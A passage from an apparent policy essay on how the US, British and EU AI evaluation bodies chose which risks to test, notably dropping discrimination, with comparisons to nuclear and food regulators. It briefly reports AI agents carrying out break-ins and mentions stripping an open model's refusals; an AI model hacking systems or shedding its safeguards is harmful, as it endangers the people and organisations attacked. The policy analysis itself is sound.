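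The safeguard results are harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks. Ten tasks is a small sample. Even if it was a fair one, a model that refused a quarter of such work would still refuse none of the ten about once in 18 attempts. GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. The centre notes that this test did not check accuracy, so a model would score as more dangerous for giving long, wrong instructions.

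The capability comparison is also hard to apply to real attackers. The centre switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. The public cannot do that, but anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can run it without filters and remove its tendency to refuse. An ordinary criminal might therefore get more help from GLM-5.2 than from a stronger American model. The centre acknowledges that people can remove an open model's safeguards, but it did not test a version without them.

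The GLM-5.2 assessment covers capabilities, resistance to hijacking and safeguards. It has no section on political content, although the administration had asked for that subject in both the 2025 mandate and the AI Action Plan. So even an explicit instruction does not guarantee that testers will run every test on every model.

### From discrimination to "ideological bias"

Bias had by then returned to federal policy with a different meaning. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to "prevent woke AI in the Federal government", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) puts it. HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* describes its aim as protecting government tools from ideological bias. Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. A developer breaks the neutrality principle by deliberately building partisan or ideological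 judgements into a model's answers. The order's main example of such an ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion.

An evaluator can test for discrimination in hiring by counting shortlisted applicants, but testing for ideological bias requires asking a model political questions and judging whether its answers lean one way. A model can pass one test and fail the other. For example, it might describe both sides of the immigration debate fairly and still give immigrants' job applications lower scores.

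When Peter Kyle took bias out of the British institute's remit, he argued that scientists should not decide what counts as bias. Under the American order, the officials who buy the software still have to decide whether a model is neutral, and they may know less about measurement than the centre's testers.

The purchasing rules also have more force than the centre's findings. A company that breaks them can lose a government contract, but nobody has to act when the centre finds that a model helps with weapons. The centre's one connection to purchasing is an agreement, listed by NIST, to support evaluations of AI when agencies procure it. The agreement is with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government. If an agency asked, officials could also use it to test for discrimination in software that sorts job applications or benefit claims.

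### Control over publication

In early June 2026, several officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments. The Hindustan Times reported that the halt would last while agencies carried out the executive order Trump had just signed, and that the centre would keep testing models internally. Unpublished tests do little for the public unless officials or the developer act on them. The order's policy clause (Federal Register, 2026) covers protecting computer systems and American intellectual property and developing advanced AI, but doesn't mention informing the public.

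The halt was only partial. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a release date of 17 July, more than a month after the reported instruction. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but since the autumn renaming NIST has released guidance from the centre on preparing for incidents during model training and evaluation. Officials may be allowing guidance and reports on Chinese models while holding back findings about American ones. But nobody in the administration has confirmed such a rule, and one assessment is weak evidence for it.

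The centre can reasonably withhold some findings. A report that explains how to bypass a model's safeguards could help attackers, and developers may share less if they expect embarrassment. Neither reason requires the centre to withhold the list of risks it tested.

Developers did not welcome the centre's loss of influence. OpenAI talked to officials about preserving the centre's power, and later asked policymakers to give it more money and support. The company may value skilled testers, or it may prefer a unit whose mandate is to be industry's point of contact over security officials who might delay a release. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow innovation. In August members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped.

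### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The June order also called for a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models before release, which the administration finalised by the start of August. The tests measure models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). At least as officials described it, the framework is narrower than the centre's own mandate, which also covers biological and chemical risks. The announcement came days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed some of that summer's break-ins by AI agents, so officials had a recent example of the hacking risk they chose to test for.

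In September the framework was still secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor a developer has to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily disclosed that his company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive". Outsiders could not tell from this how demanding the test was.

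Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that secrecy defeats the purpose of an evaluation, which is to give people a reason beyond the developer's word to trust its claims. Secrecy lets critics suspect favouritism when the administration approves a model, and lets developers suspect political punishment when it blocks one. The article accepts that officials should keep details useful to attackers secret, but argues that this doesn't justify hiding which models the framework covers or what criteria the evaluators use.

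The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But Cairncross's office later declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot even name the rows of a coverage table for this framework.

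### Closer to the White House

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days into the job. Tom's Hardware cites a *Washington Post* report that officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had given up Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the job. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. A temporary director is poorly placed to start a programme that takes a year to produce results, or to defend one that the White House dislikes.

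In about April, Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, to manage the centre jointly with him, according to the report that CNA relayed in October. The three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. On 8 November, the Associated Press revealed that the centre's staff had been reporting informally to a White House office.

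Critics see political interference, and recent events give them some grounds. The White House had already removed a director, got an announcement deleted and restricted publication. Cairncross, who had a part in restricting publication, would now be one of the two people receiving the centre's reports.

Supporters make a strong case for greater influence, because the centre had little while it worked at a distance. In 2026 the government used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre appears to have tested one of them only days earlier, but Transformer found that the centre's work had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members. A June national security memorandum also named security officials in its section on AI threats, but not the centre. Testers who work next to the president's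 advisers might be harder to ignore.

The centre would also benefit from the extra money that supporters hope for. About a third of its 2026 funding comes from the temporary loan, and Congress provides the rest.

The two readings are compatible, because a finding could reach the president's advisers within a day and change their decision without the public learning of it. The arrangement would then make the tests more useful to government and less useful to everyone else. A critical assessment of a leading American model, published by the centre, would be good evidence against interference. In late November, the newest assessment on the centre's NIST page was still the one of GLM-5.2.

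For societal harms, who the supervisors are may matter as much as their motives. Kratsios is responsible for science and technology policy and Cairncross for cybersecurity. Neither office focuses mainly on discrimination or consumer protection, so staff who want to test for problems in these areas have no obvious ally among the supervisors.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Some of the subjects missing from the centre's mandate have reappeared in that of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump set up under Jay Clayton in October 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it will examine risks in finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services, biosecurity and the water supply. Its report, due within 120 days, should also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of too much regulation.

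On paper, this is a wider scope than the centre has had since 2025. One of the Force's vice-chairs, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission, whose duties include consumer protection. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the Force will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations along with infrastructure providers and AI companies. But the Force is a study group with no testers of its own. It can recommend that others test for threats to civil liberties.

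Its leaders have also said roughly what they expect to conclude. Officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that industry would remain the main manager of AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The charter's stated task is to find ways to strengthen the government's response under its existing powers. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes Clayton as calling super intelligence "a national security issue" and reports his view that existing laws on consumer protection and faulty products can deal with other harms.

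Clayton's view has some merit, since a person injured by a product can sue without waiting for a new agency. But an applicant who suspects that a model rated her lower because of her name would need evidence in court, and the government unit with the best access to such models does not look for it.

Trump has asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a separate report on AI risks. Sacks co-chairs that council and is an outside participant in the Force, so his views on overzealous testing will be heard in both studies. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force lacks a lasting strategy authorized by Congress.

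Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to investigate AI companies, their disclosure of safety incidents and the White House's ties to the industry. Committees with subpoena powers could demand the centre's unpublished assessments and the testing framework. The new majorities take office in January 2027, about a month before the Force's report is due.

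## Does wide consultation produce a wide scope?

British ministers and the Trump administration each narrowed a mandate without first consulting many outsiders. The EU consulted far more widely when it drew up its code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2024 and 2025. The code is a set of voluntary rules that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter have to consider possible harms to privacy, mental health, economic security and freedom from discrimination, which is more than British ministers have asked of their institute since 2025. But the code requires a full assessment in every case for only four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber-attack and harmful manipulation.

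Although the code covers tests run by developers rather than by the government, it works much like a mandate because the AI Office uses it to judge whether the developers who signed it have done enough.

### What the AI Act counts as a systemic risk

The Act gives extra duties to developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Its definition, reproduced in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), has three parts:

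- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

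The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The definition therefore covers fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination. The Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but create no duties, go further. *Recital 110*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, mentions discriminatory content, says that systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and lists the ways in which models can cause "harmful bias and discrimination".

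A model that discriminates against some job applicants by scoring them lower easily meets two of the three conditions. It harms a fundamental right, and the fault can spread to every recruitment tool built on the model. Whether it meets the third depends on the word "specific", which the code's drafters had to choose how to read. If it means that only the most advanced models create the risk, discrimination doesn't qualify, because much weaker models discriminate too. But weaker models also help hackers, so this reading, applied strictly enough, would also exclude cyber-attack. If "specific" means that advanced capabilities make a risk considerably worse, discrimination might qualify, because employers will trust a more capable model with more decisions.

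### Who took part and who wrote the text

The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to chair the work and write the drafts. They say in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the office selected them for expertise, experience and independence, including a lack of financial interests, and for a balance of gender and geography. Nine of them were responsible for the safety chapter, including Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

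The other participants commented on what the experts wrote. The European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* describes a plenary of nearly 1,000 stakeholders, along with representatives of EU member states. Participants joined working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, a survey on the first draft drew 354, and a survey on the second drew 336. In the first survey, the European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), participants gave their opinion of each measure. The Commission promised that the final code would reflect submissions "as far as possible" within the law.

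Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which is reasonable because they have to carry out the assessments and know which ones are practical. The chairs also met national governments and members of the European Parliament, but their list of consultations in the third draft includes no separate workshops for civil society or for people harmed by AI systems.

The timetable favoured organisations with staff to spare. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, from 14 to 28 November 2024. The second draft, with 21 commitments and many more detailed measures, appeared on 19 December, and comments were due by 15 January, a period that included Christmas. A large developer can divide such a document among its lawyers, engineers and policy staff, while a small charity that represents disabled job applicants may have one person to read it all.

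The comments changed the text. In the first draft, the chairs wanted the safety report that a developer sends to the AI Office to match the one it uses for its own decisions. They dropped this requirement after some respondents called it onerous and warned that company lawyers might start to demand approval before staff could research systemic risks. Like the members of the American centre's consortium, participants could influence how developers assess risks, but they didn't control which risks developers assess.

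The chairs did not have full control either. In a note in the second draft, the AI Office pointed out that "systemic risk" is a legal concept that must mean the same for every provider, whether or not it signs the code. The office suggested that the list of risks might therefore belong in the office's own guidelines. Participants could spend weeks debating a list that the office might then remove from the code.

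### How discrimination left the compulsory list

Discrimination was on the main list for the first two drafts and came off it in the third.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Main list | Main list | Main list | Compulsory |
| Cyber-attack | Main list | Main list | Main list | Compulsory |
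| Loss of control | Main list | Main list | Main list | Compulsory |
| AI that does AI research | Main list | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Main list | Main list | Main list | Compulsory |
| Discrimination | Main list | Main list | Optional | An example to consider |
| Privacy | Not on the main list | To consider | Optional | An example to consider |

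Two law firms' summaries, Akin Gump's *EU AI Act in Action* and DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, list the same six risks in the first draft. At that stage, civil society objected to the wording. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, complained that the draft covered only discrimination that was both "large-scale" and "illegal" (CDT, 2024). It feared that developers would neglect discrimination against small minorities, whom the law most needs to protect. It also pointed out that nobody yet knows exactly how anti-discrimination law applies to these models, so developers could disagree about what is illegal.

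The chairs kept both words in the second draft but explained the risk more fully. They gave the example of many organisations using a model for important automated decisions, and of other companies unknowingly building its biases into their products. They also excluded intentional misuse, almost the reverse of the British focus on criminals.

Three months later the chairs moved discrimination to a list of other risks "for potential consideration". CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that developers didn't have to assess discrimination or privacy risks, even though the Act's recital names both. The change followed a survey with 336 submissions, but that number doesn't show how many respondents wanted it.

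In the final version, civil society won back some of what it had lost. The chairs replaced the optional list with five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and a list of examples on which developers "will draw". The examples include discrimination, privacy, public mental health, economic security, false content, the environment and the concentration of power.

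### What a developer has to do about discrimination

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out two ways for a developer to identify risks. The developer takes the four specified risks as given. It also lists risks that its model might pose, examines their characteristics and decides which of them are systemic. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that analysed the final code, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, both describe this wider search as required of signatories. A developer that ignored fundamental rights would therefore break its commitments.

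But a developer could consider discrimination without testing for it. Suppose a developer knows its new model might mark down applicants with foreign names, so it puts discrimination on its initial list. It then checks the characteristics that the code calls essential, the first of which is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Because its previous, much weaker model had the same fault, the developer concludes that the risk is not systemic and runs no test. The AI Office could challenge that conclusion, but would have to notice it first.

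For each risk that stays on the list, the developer has to write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), a reader's edition by one of the vice-chairs, gives the detailed requirements. Testers need enough computing power and access to versions of the model with few safeguards, and at least 20 working days is appropriate for most risks and methods. The developer must usually bring in independent evaluators. These requirements apply to any risk that the developer itself identifies as systemic, so a company that identifies discrimination as a systemic risk takes on a good deal of extra work.

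The code also lists discrimination among the model tendencies that could give rise to systemic risks. A developer might therefore examine bias as a possible cause of another risk, such as manipulation that exploits people's ethnicity or religion. This doesn't help a job applicant rejected because of a biased model, since she hasn't been manipulated.

### Why the chairs preferred a short list

In the second draft, the chairs published the considerations they had used to pick the main risks, which included discrimination. Some came from the legal definition, and others concerned the nature of the harm, such as how fast it spreads and whether anybody can reverse it. Three were practical: major international frameworks should recognise the risk, developers should be able to assess it, and somebody should already have shown that at least part of it is measurable. The British institute had measured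 bias in career advice months earlier, so measurability is unlikely to explain why discrimination's place on the list changed between December and March.

The legal definition is a more likely reason. In the statement that opens *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the final text, the chairs say the "core component" of the definition is that a risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. They asked the Commission to state clearly that the obligations apply only to such risks. In March, CDT had guessed that a similar reading was behind the third draft, and called that reading narrow.

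The chairs were also worried about the number of companies covered. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. A small company with a model well behind the best shouldn't have to run the same assessments as OpenAI. That is a reason to raise the threshold, which the chairs also recommended, but not to remove discrimination from the duties of the few companies that remain above it.

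Their reading of the definition is reasonable, but the recital shows that lawmakers thought bias could be a systemic risk. The law therefore allowed the chairs either to keep discrimination on the main list or to drop it. The Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, including recruitment tools, may address discrimination once they apply, but they fall mainly on the company that makes the tool, which may be unable to correct a bias in a model supplied by another company.

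Manipulation stayed in every draft, even though it too threatens fundamental rights, just as Britain kept research on persuasion after dropping tests for discrimination. Ministers and a small advisory board shaped the British list, while the other came out of a very wide consultation. Both lists focused on what the most advanced models can newly do. That includes persuasion, which improves with each generation of models, but not discrimination, a fault that old and new models share. This focus seems to explain the two lists better than the number of people consulted.

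### Objections from campaigners and companies

In March 2025, civil society organisations that had taken part in the drafting protested in a joint letter published by CDT (2025). They argued that the third draft mentioned fundamental rights only for information and did not tell developers where to start investigating. They thought this made the code a poor model for the technical standards that the chairs expected to replace it. They also said the draft departed from the *International AI Safety Report*, which accepts that general-purpose models pose risks to fundamental rights. This argument is awkward for the chairs because Bengio, one of them, also led that report, but the code had to fit a legal definition that did not limit which risks the report could cover.

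Unlike the anti-discrimination groups, rights-holders such as authors, musicians and publishers did not have to argue that their subject belonged in the code. The Act itself obliges every developer of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy, so the code needed a chapter on copyright whatever the chairs thought of the subject. A coalition of creative-industry groups still called the outcome a missed opportunity in July 2025, but they were arguing about how strong the chapter was.

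Companies disagreed about the code. Hugging Face, which runs the leading platform for sharing models, called the first draft an important step towards transparency and safe deployment in *EU AI Act* (2024). By the end of July 2025, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the final version. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

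The number of private workshops developers attended is weak evidence that they used them to get discrimination removed from the list of risks. They had the opportunity, and a shorter list saves them work. But the chairs had no financial stake in the result, their legal argument is plausible without any lobbying, and the three risks that remained besides manipulation are expensive to assess. A record of what developers asked for in the workshops would be better evidence.

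### Who can still widen the list

The AI Office could get developers to consider discrimination again without rewriting the code. Developers drawing up their initial list must take into account relevant information from the office, the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, and other initiatives the office endorses for this purpose. The code gives the international network of AI safety institutes as an example. If the office published a notice explaining when it considers bias in a model to be a systemic risk, developers would find it much harder to dismiss the subject in a paragraph.

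The scientific panel can also send the Commission a "qualified alert", after which the Commission can decide that a model below the computing threshold has systemic risk and is subject to the full set of duties. The Act also lets the panel raise an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and that wording does not limit alerts to the four specified risks.

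The advisory forum has a broader membership than the scientific panel but weaker powers. The Act reserves its places for a balanced mix of large and small companies, civil society and academics, and gives the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency a permanent seat. The forum is the obvious place to raise discrimination. It can write opinions and recommendations for the Commission, but only the scientific panel can send a formal alert.

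The office's powers to enforce these duties began in August 2026 for new models and extend to existing ones a year later (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). It's therefore too early to judge the code by its enforcement.

A shortage of staff may limit the office more than the law does. In their closing statement, the chairs urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They praised the existing staff but said that urgent deadlines left nobody assigned to watch the frontier of AI development. They recommended the British institute's recruitment as a model, including its use of head-hunters, higher pay and trips to California. If the office struggles to check the four compulsory risk assessments, it is unlikely to look for other risks. The chairs also proposed reviewing the chapter about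 every two years with input from stakeholders, so campaigners may get another chance to influence it.

### What partners in other countries add

Governments can also widen their view by testing models together. The international network began in 2024 as a group of AI safety institutes and later replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". The new name describes the members' joint work but does not specify which harms they look for.

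Its members do not have equal access to what they might test. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, observes that the British and American institutes are in the same countries as leading developers and so get information more directly than the rest. She proposes that they share it in three tiers:

- They would freely share evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of AI incidents and lessons about running an institute.
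- They would decide case by case on detailed test methods, risk estimates and the results of tests once a model is public.
- They would normally keep back unreleased models, results from before release and developers' secrets.

Thurnherr would restrict early sharing because a developer whose secrets leaked might stop cooperating with institutes that can't compel it, and because a rival state or a criminal could learn from a leaked result which capabilities to pursue. But under her scheme most members would see an advanced model's results only after its release, when it is too late to ask for a different test. They would also adopt standards that two well-connected institutes had written for their own priorities. Thurnherr herself warns of a research "monoculture" if institutes share so much that nobody checks the others' methods.

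Partners who speak other languages can still find problems that a single country would miss. In a joint exercise that the network reported in 2025, institutes tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. A language model marked the answers and people checked them. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automatic marking both varied between languages, which an institute testing only in English would not have seen.

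Testing in more languages did not widen the range of harms covered, since discrimination was not one of the five subjects. Singapore's government had already shown that a multinational exercise could study discrimination. In late 2024 it worked with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI, to bring together people from nine Asian countries, who tried to get four language models to produce cultural stereotypes in English and in their own languages. The organisers wanted people who knew the cultures concerned, because an outsider may not recognise an insult about a particular region or ethnic group. The exercise covered bias because Singapore chose it as the subject, and the participants then improved the test.

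Some countries have little chance to contribute even that much. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that no African country hosts a dedicated AI safety institute, and that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Kenya was still a founding member of the network. A government without an institute can send a delegate to meetings, but it will find it hard to build and run a test in Kiswahili and debate the results with the British team.

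Segun and colleagues want an African institute, an annual forum under the African Union, and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. They also define safety more broadly than the British or American bodies do, including labour disruption, environmental costs and dependence on foreign technology. But some of their concerns would fit a narrow mandate. They cite OpenAI's discovery that a self-described youth organisation had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles meant to influence Ghana's presidential election. Manipulation is one of the four risks that the EU requires developers to assess, but a developer that tested for it only in European elections might not notice how well its model could manipulate voters in Ghana.

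When India's government announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, it framed the problem differently, describing research suited to the country's social, cultural and linguistic diversity, which a network of universities and other partners would carry out. The national AI programme that houses the institute has funded work on reducing bias and detecting deepfakes. These are research projects, not tests of the most advanced models before release, so they don't fill the gap that Britain left. But bias was on India's agenda because the government included it in the institute's purpose, whereas Europe dropped it from the compulsory list despite a very wide consultation.

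## What do regulators in other fields show?

Government AI evaluation bodies are three years old, too new for anyone to see how a change of mandate affects what they find. Regulators of nuclear power, food, crops, medicines and cars have longer records. In each field, somebody decided which harms to test for, and outsiders tried to change that decision.

If a government lets new people take part in a decision and the tests change two years later, an accident or a court ruling in between may have caused the change. The evidence that the newcomers caused it is stronger when they asked for that particular change, officials adopted it, and nothing else explains the timing better.

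### Nuclear power in the United States

In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: building nuclear weapons, encouraging a private nuclear industry and protecting the public from that industry's hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000), by the official historian of the agency that later took over the regulation, calls these jobs "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". Fear of the Soviet Union created much of the urgency to develop nuclear power, and one commissioner spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". Utilities and manufacturers had a lot of influence because the AEC needed them to invest. Another commissioner, Willard Libby, worried in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the technology.

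The conflict showed in 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The commissioners granted a conditional permit anyway, by three votes to one, and refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy of the report. In 1957, Congress responded by establishing the panel in law and requiring the AEC to publish the panel's reports on licensing cases. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because Congress had attached them to an insurance bill the industry badly wanted.

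Promotion also affected which tests the AEC paid for. By the late 1960s, its safety experts worried most that a large reactor would lose its cooling water and melt. The AEC planned a test reactor in Idaho to study such accidents, but it diverted money from this and other safety research to the "breeder" reactor, which it hoped would be the future of nuclear power. In 1970 and 1971, researchers ran preliminary experiments on an electrically heated core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency cooling water escaped through the break without reaching the core. A real core was 144 inches long and had different cooling channels, so the experiments did not show that real systems would fail. But utilities had ordered 68 reactors between 1966 and 1968, before anyone had run even these tests. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and at first withheld them from the congressional committee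 that oversaw it.

Other harms were outside the AEC's mandate. Nuclear plants discharged warm water that could kill fish, and campaigners wanted the AEC to regulate it. The AEC replied that the 1954 law covered only radiation, and the federal courts agreed. It also opposed bills to give it this power unless coal plants had to meet the same conditions, because cooling equipment would have made nuclear power less competitive. Discrimination is in a similar position in AI evaluation today. Nobody had to show that the harm from warm water was small, because it was considered someone else's responsibility. Congress eventually gave the AEC the power and applied the rules to most coal plants too. By then many utilities were already adding cooling systems because they had found that lawsuits and delays cost more.

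Outsiders forced a larger change through the courts. A law that took effect in 1970 required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC chose to rely on other agencies' environmental assessments and to discuss the subject at licensing hearings only if somebody raised it. Environmentalists sued over a plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's interpretation of the law "makes a mockery of the Act". The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, decided not to appeal.

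The critics influenced the AEC even though most specialists thought the risk from radiation was far smaller than they claimed. Two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory calculated that if everyone in the country received the permitted dose, it would cause 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year, an estimate they later raised to 32,000. In June 1971 the AEC proposed design targets that cut permitted releases about a hundredfold, partly to reassure the public.

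All of this happened before the AEC was broken up. By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it. President Ford signed the law splitting the AEC that October, and the NRC opened in January 1975 alongside a separate agency for energy research (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Walker thinks the NRC's safety judgements were harder to override than those of the AEC's regulatory staff, though he calls his findings on events after 1971 tentative.

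The new mandate did not change which accidents the regulators considered. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and about half the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated found, in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, that some of the AEC's "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC. Licence applicants had to analyse only accidents with a single failure, not those with two independent failures, as in this accident. The NRC had also paid little attention to how plants trained their operators. Only after the accident did it begin to study small leaks and human error and put at least two resident inspectors at each plant. The accident explains these changes much better than the earlier split does.

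Neither the British institute nor the US centre has a conflict as severe as the AEC's, since neither is responsible for building up an AI industry. But the British testers now share a department with officials who promote AI in government, and the US centre has a duty to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The nuclear case suggests that separating testers from promoters would help protect unwelcome findings, but it gives less reason to expect that the testers would start looking for different harms.

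Separation can also weaken again. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reports that under an executive order of February 2025, the NRC's significant rules must go through a White House review. Drafts become public only once the NRC and the White House agree, and the president decides if they can't. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026) adds that the NRC's research programme will be "right-sized" and draw on work by the Energy Department, which absorbed the other half of the old AEC in 1977.

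### Mad cow disease and the Food Standards Agency

Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) also had two jobs. It supported farmers and food companies, and it was supposed to protect consumers. From 1986 it had to deal with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", a fatal brain disease that spread because farmers fed cattle protein made from other cattle. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably passed to humans. By autumn 2000, more than 80 people had died or were thought to be dying of the human form, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD).

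Many people concluded that the ministry had put farmers first. Shortly before the official inquiry published its report, the New Statesman argued that consumers' interests "hardly figure" in the ministry's calculations. Writers on regulation still often tell the story this way.

The government asked Lord Phillips, a senior judge, and two colleagues to judge the official response to BSE by what people knew at the time. The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000), however, states that it was not the ministry's policy to favour producers at consumers' expense. The Telegraph quotes the report as calling the accusation that it did so in its policy decisions "without foundation". The inquiry also found that the government had not lied about BSE, that its measures were sensible, and that most of those responsible for the response deserved credit.

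An episode from 1989 contradicts the usual account. Officials considered banning cattle offal, such as brain and spinal cord, from human food. The Independent reports that the health department feared creating a public scare and that the agriculture ministry decided on its own to go ahead with the ban.

The inquiry's criticisms were about officials' beliefs, communication and follow-through. Officials thought the risk to humans was remote and were preoccupied with preventing panic. The Telegraph's *Whitehall condemned over BSE* quotes the report's description of this approach as one "whose object was sedation". The government banned the offal in case BSE could kill people, but did not explain that possibility to the public or even to the people who had to enforce the ban. A slaughterhouse inspector who thought of BSE as a disease of cattle had little reason to worry about a scrap of spinal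 cord left on a carcass. This framing weakened a sensible precaution that ministers had already adopted.

Ministers sought and followed independent scientific advice, but the inquiry concluded they could sometimes have decided faster and better without it. One expert working party delayed a decision about sick cattle in the food chain by three months. The Lancet's editorial *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* (2000) observed that the inquiry blamed departments, committees and poor communication more than individuals.

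For years the government relied mainly on farmers and vets to report cattle that looked ill, so it did not know how many infected cattle were slaughtered while they still looked healthy. But in 1990 it also set up a unit to watch for unusual cases of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in people, although its advisers thought BSE was unlikely to spread to humans. Doctors in that unit recognised the new variant, and the inquiry judged that they had linked it to BSE about as early as anyone could reasonably have expected.

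The Food Standards Agency took over food safety in April 2000. Its design came from a 1997 report that Tony Blair had commissioned from the nutrition scientist Philip James. The agency is often described as a product of the Phillips inquiry, although the inquiry reported six months after the agency opened. Parliament made the agency's main objective to protect public health and consumers' other interests in food, and gave it the power to publish its advice to ministers. Its board discusses policy in public.

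Testing of cattle for BSE expanded greatly in 2001, but this is weak evidence of the new agency's influence because European law required the expansion, even in countries that had not reorganised their food regulators. The agency's influence is clearer in 2005, when the government followed its advice and replaced a ban on eating older cattle with a system of testing them. That change relaxed the rules, so a body with a duty to consumers does not always choose the stricter option. The law also did not fix everything the agency did, since in 2010 ministers moved nutrition policy and much food labelling in England to other departments.

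The closest parallel in AI is official reassurance. A minister who says that a security institute has found no evidence of some societal harm may believe it, as ministers in the 1990s believed that beef was safe. The comparison is weaker for discovering harm. Specialists who were looking for cases of a very rare brain disease noticed a handful in young people, but a job applicant whom a model marked down would not be recognisable in the same way.

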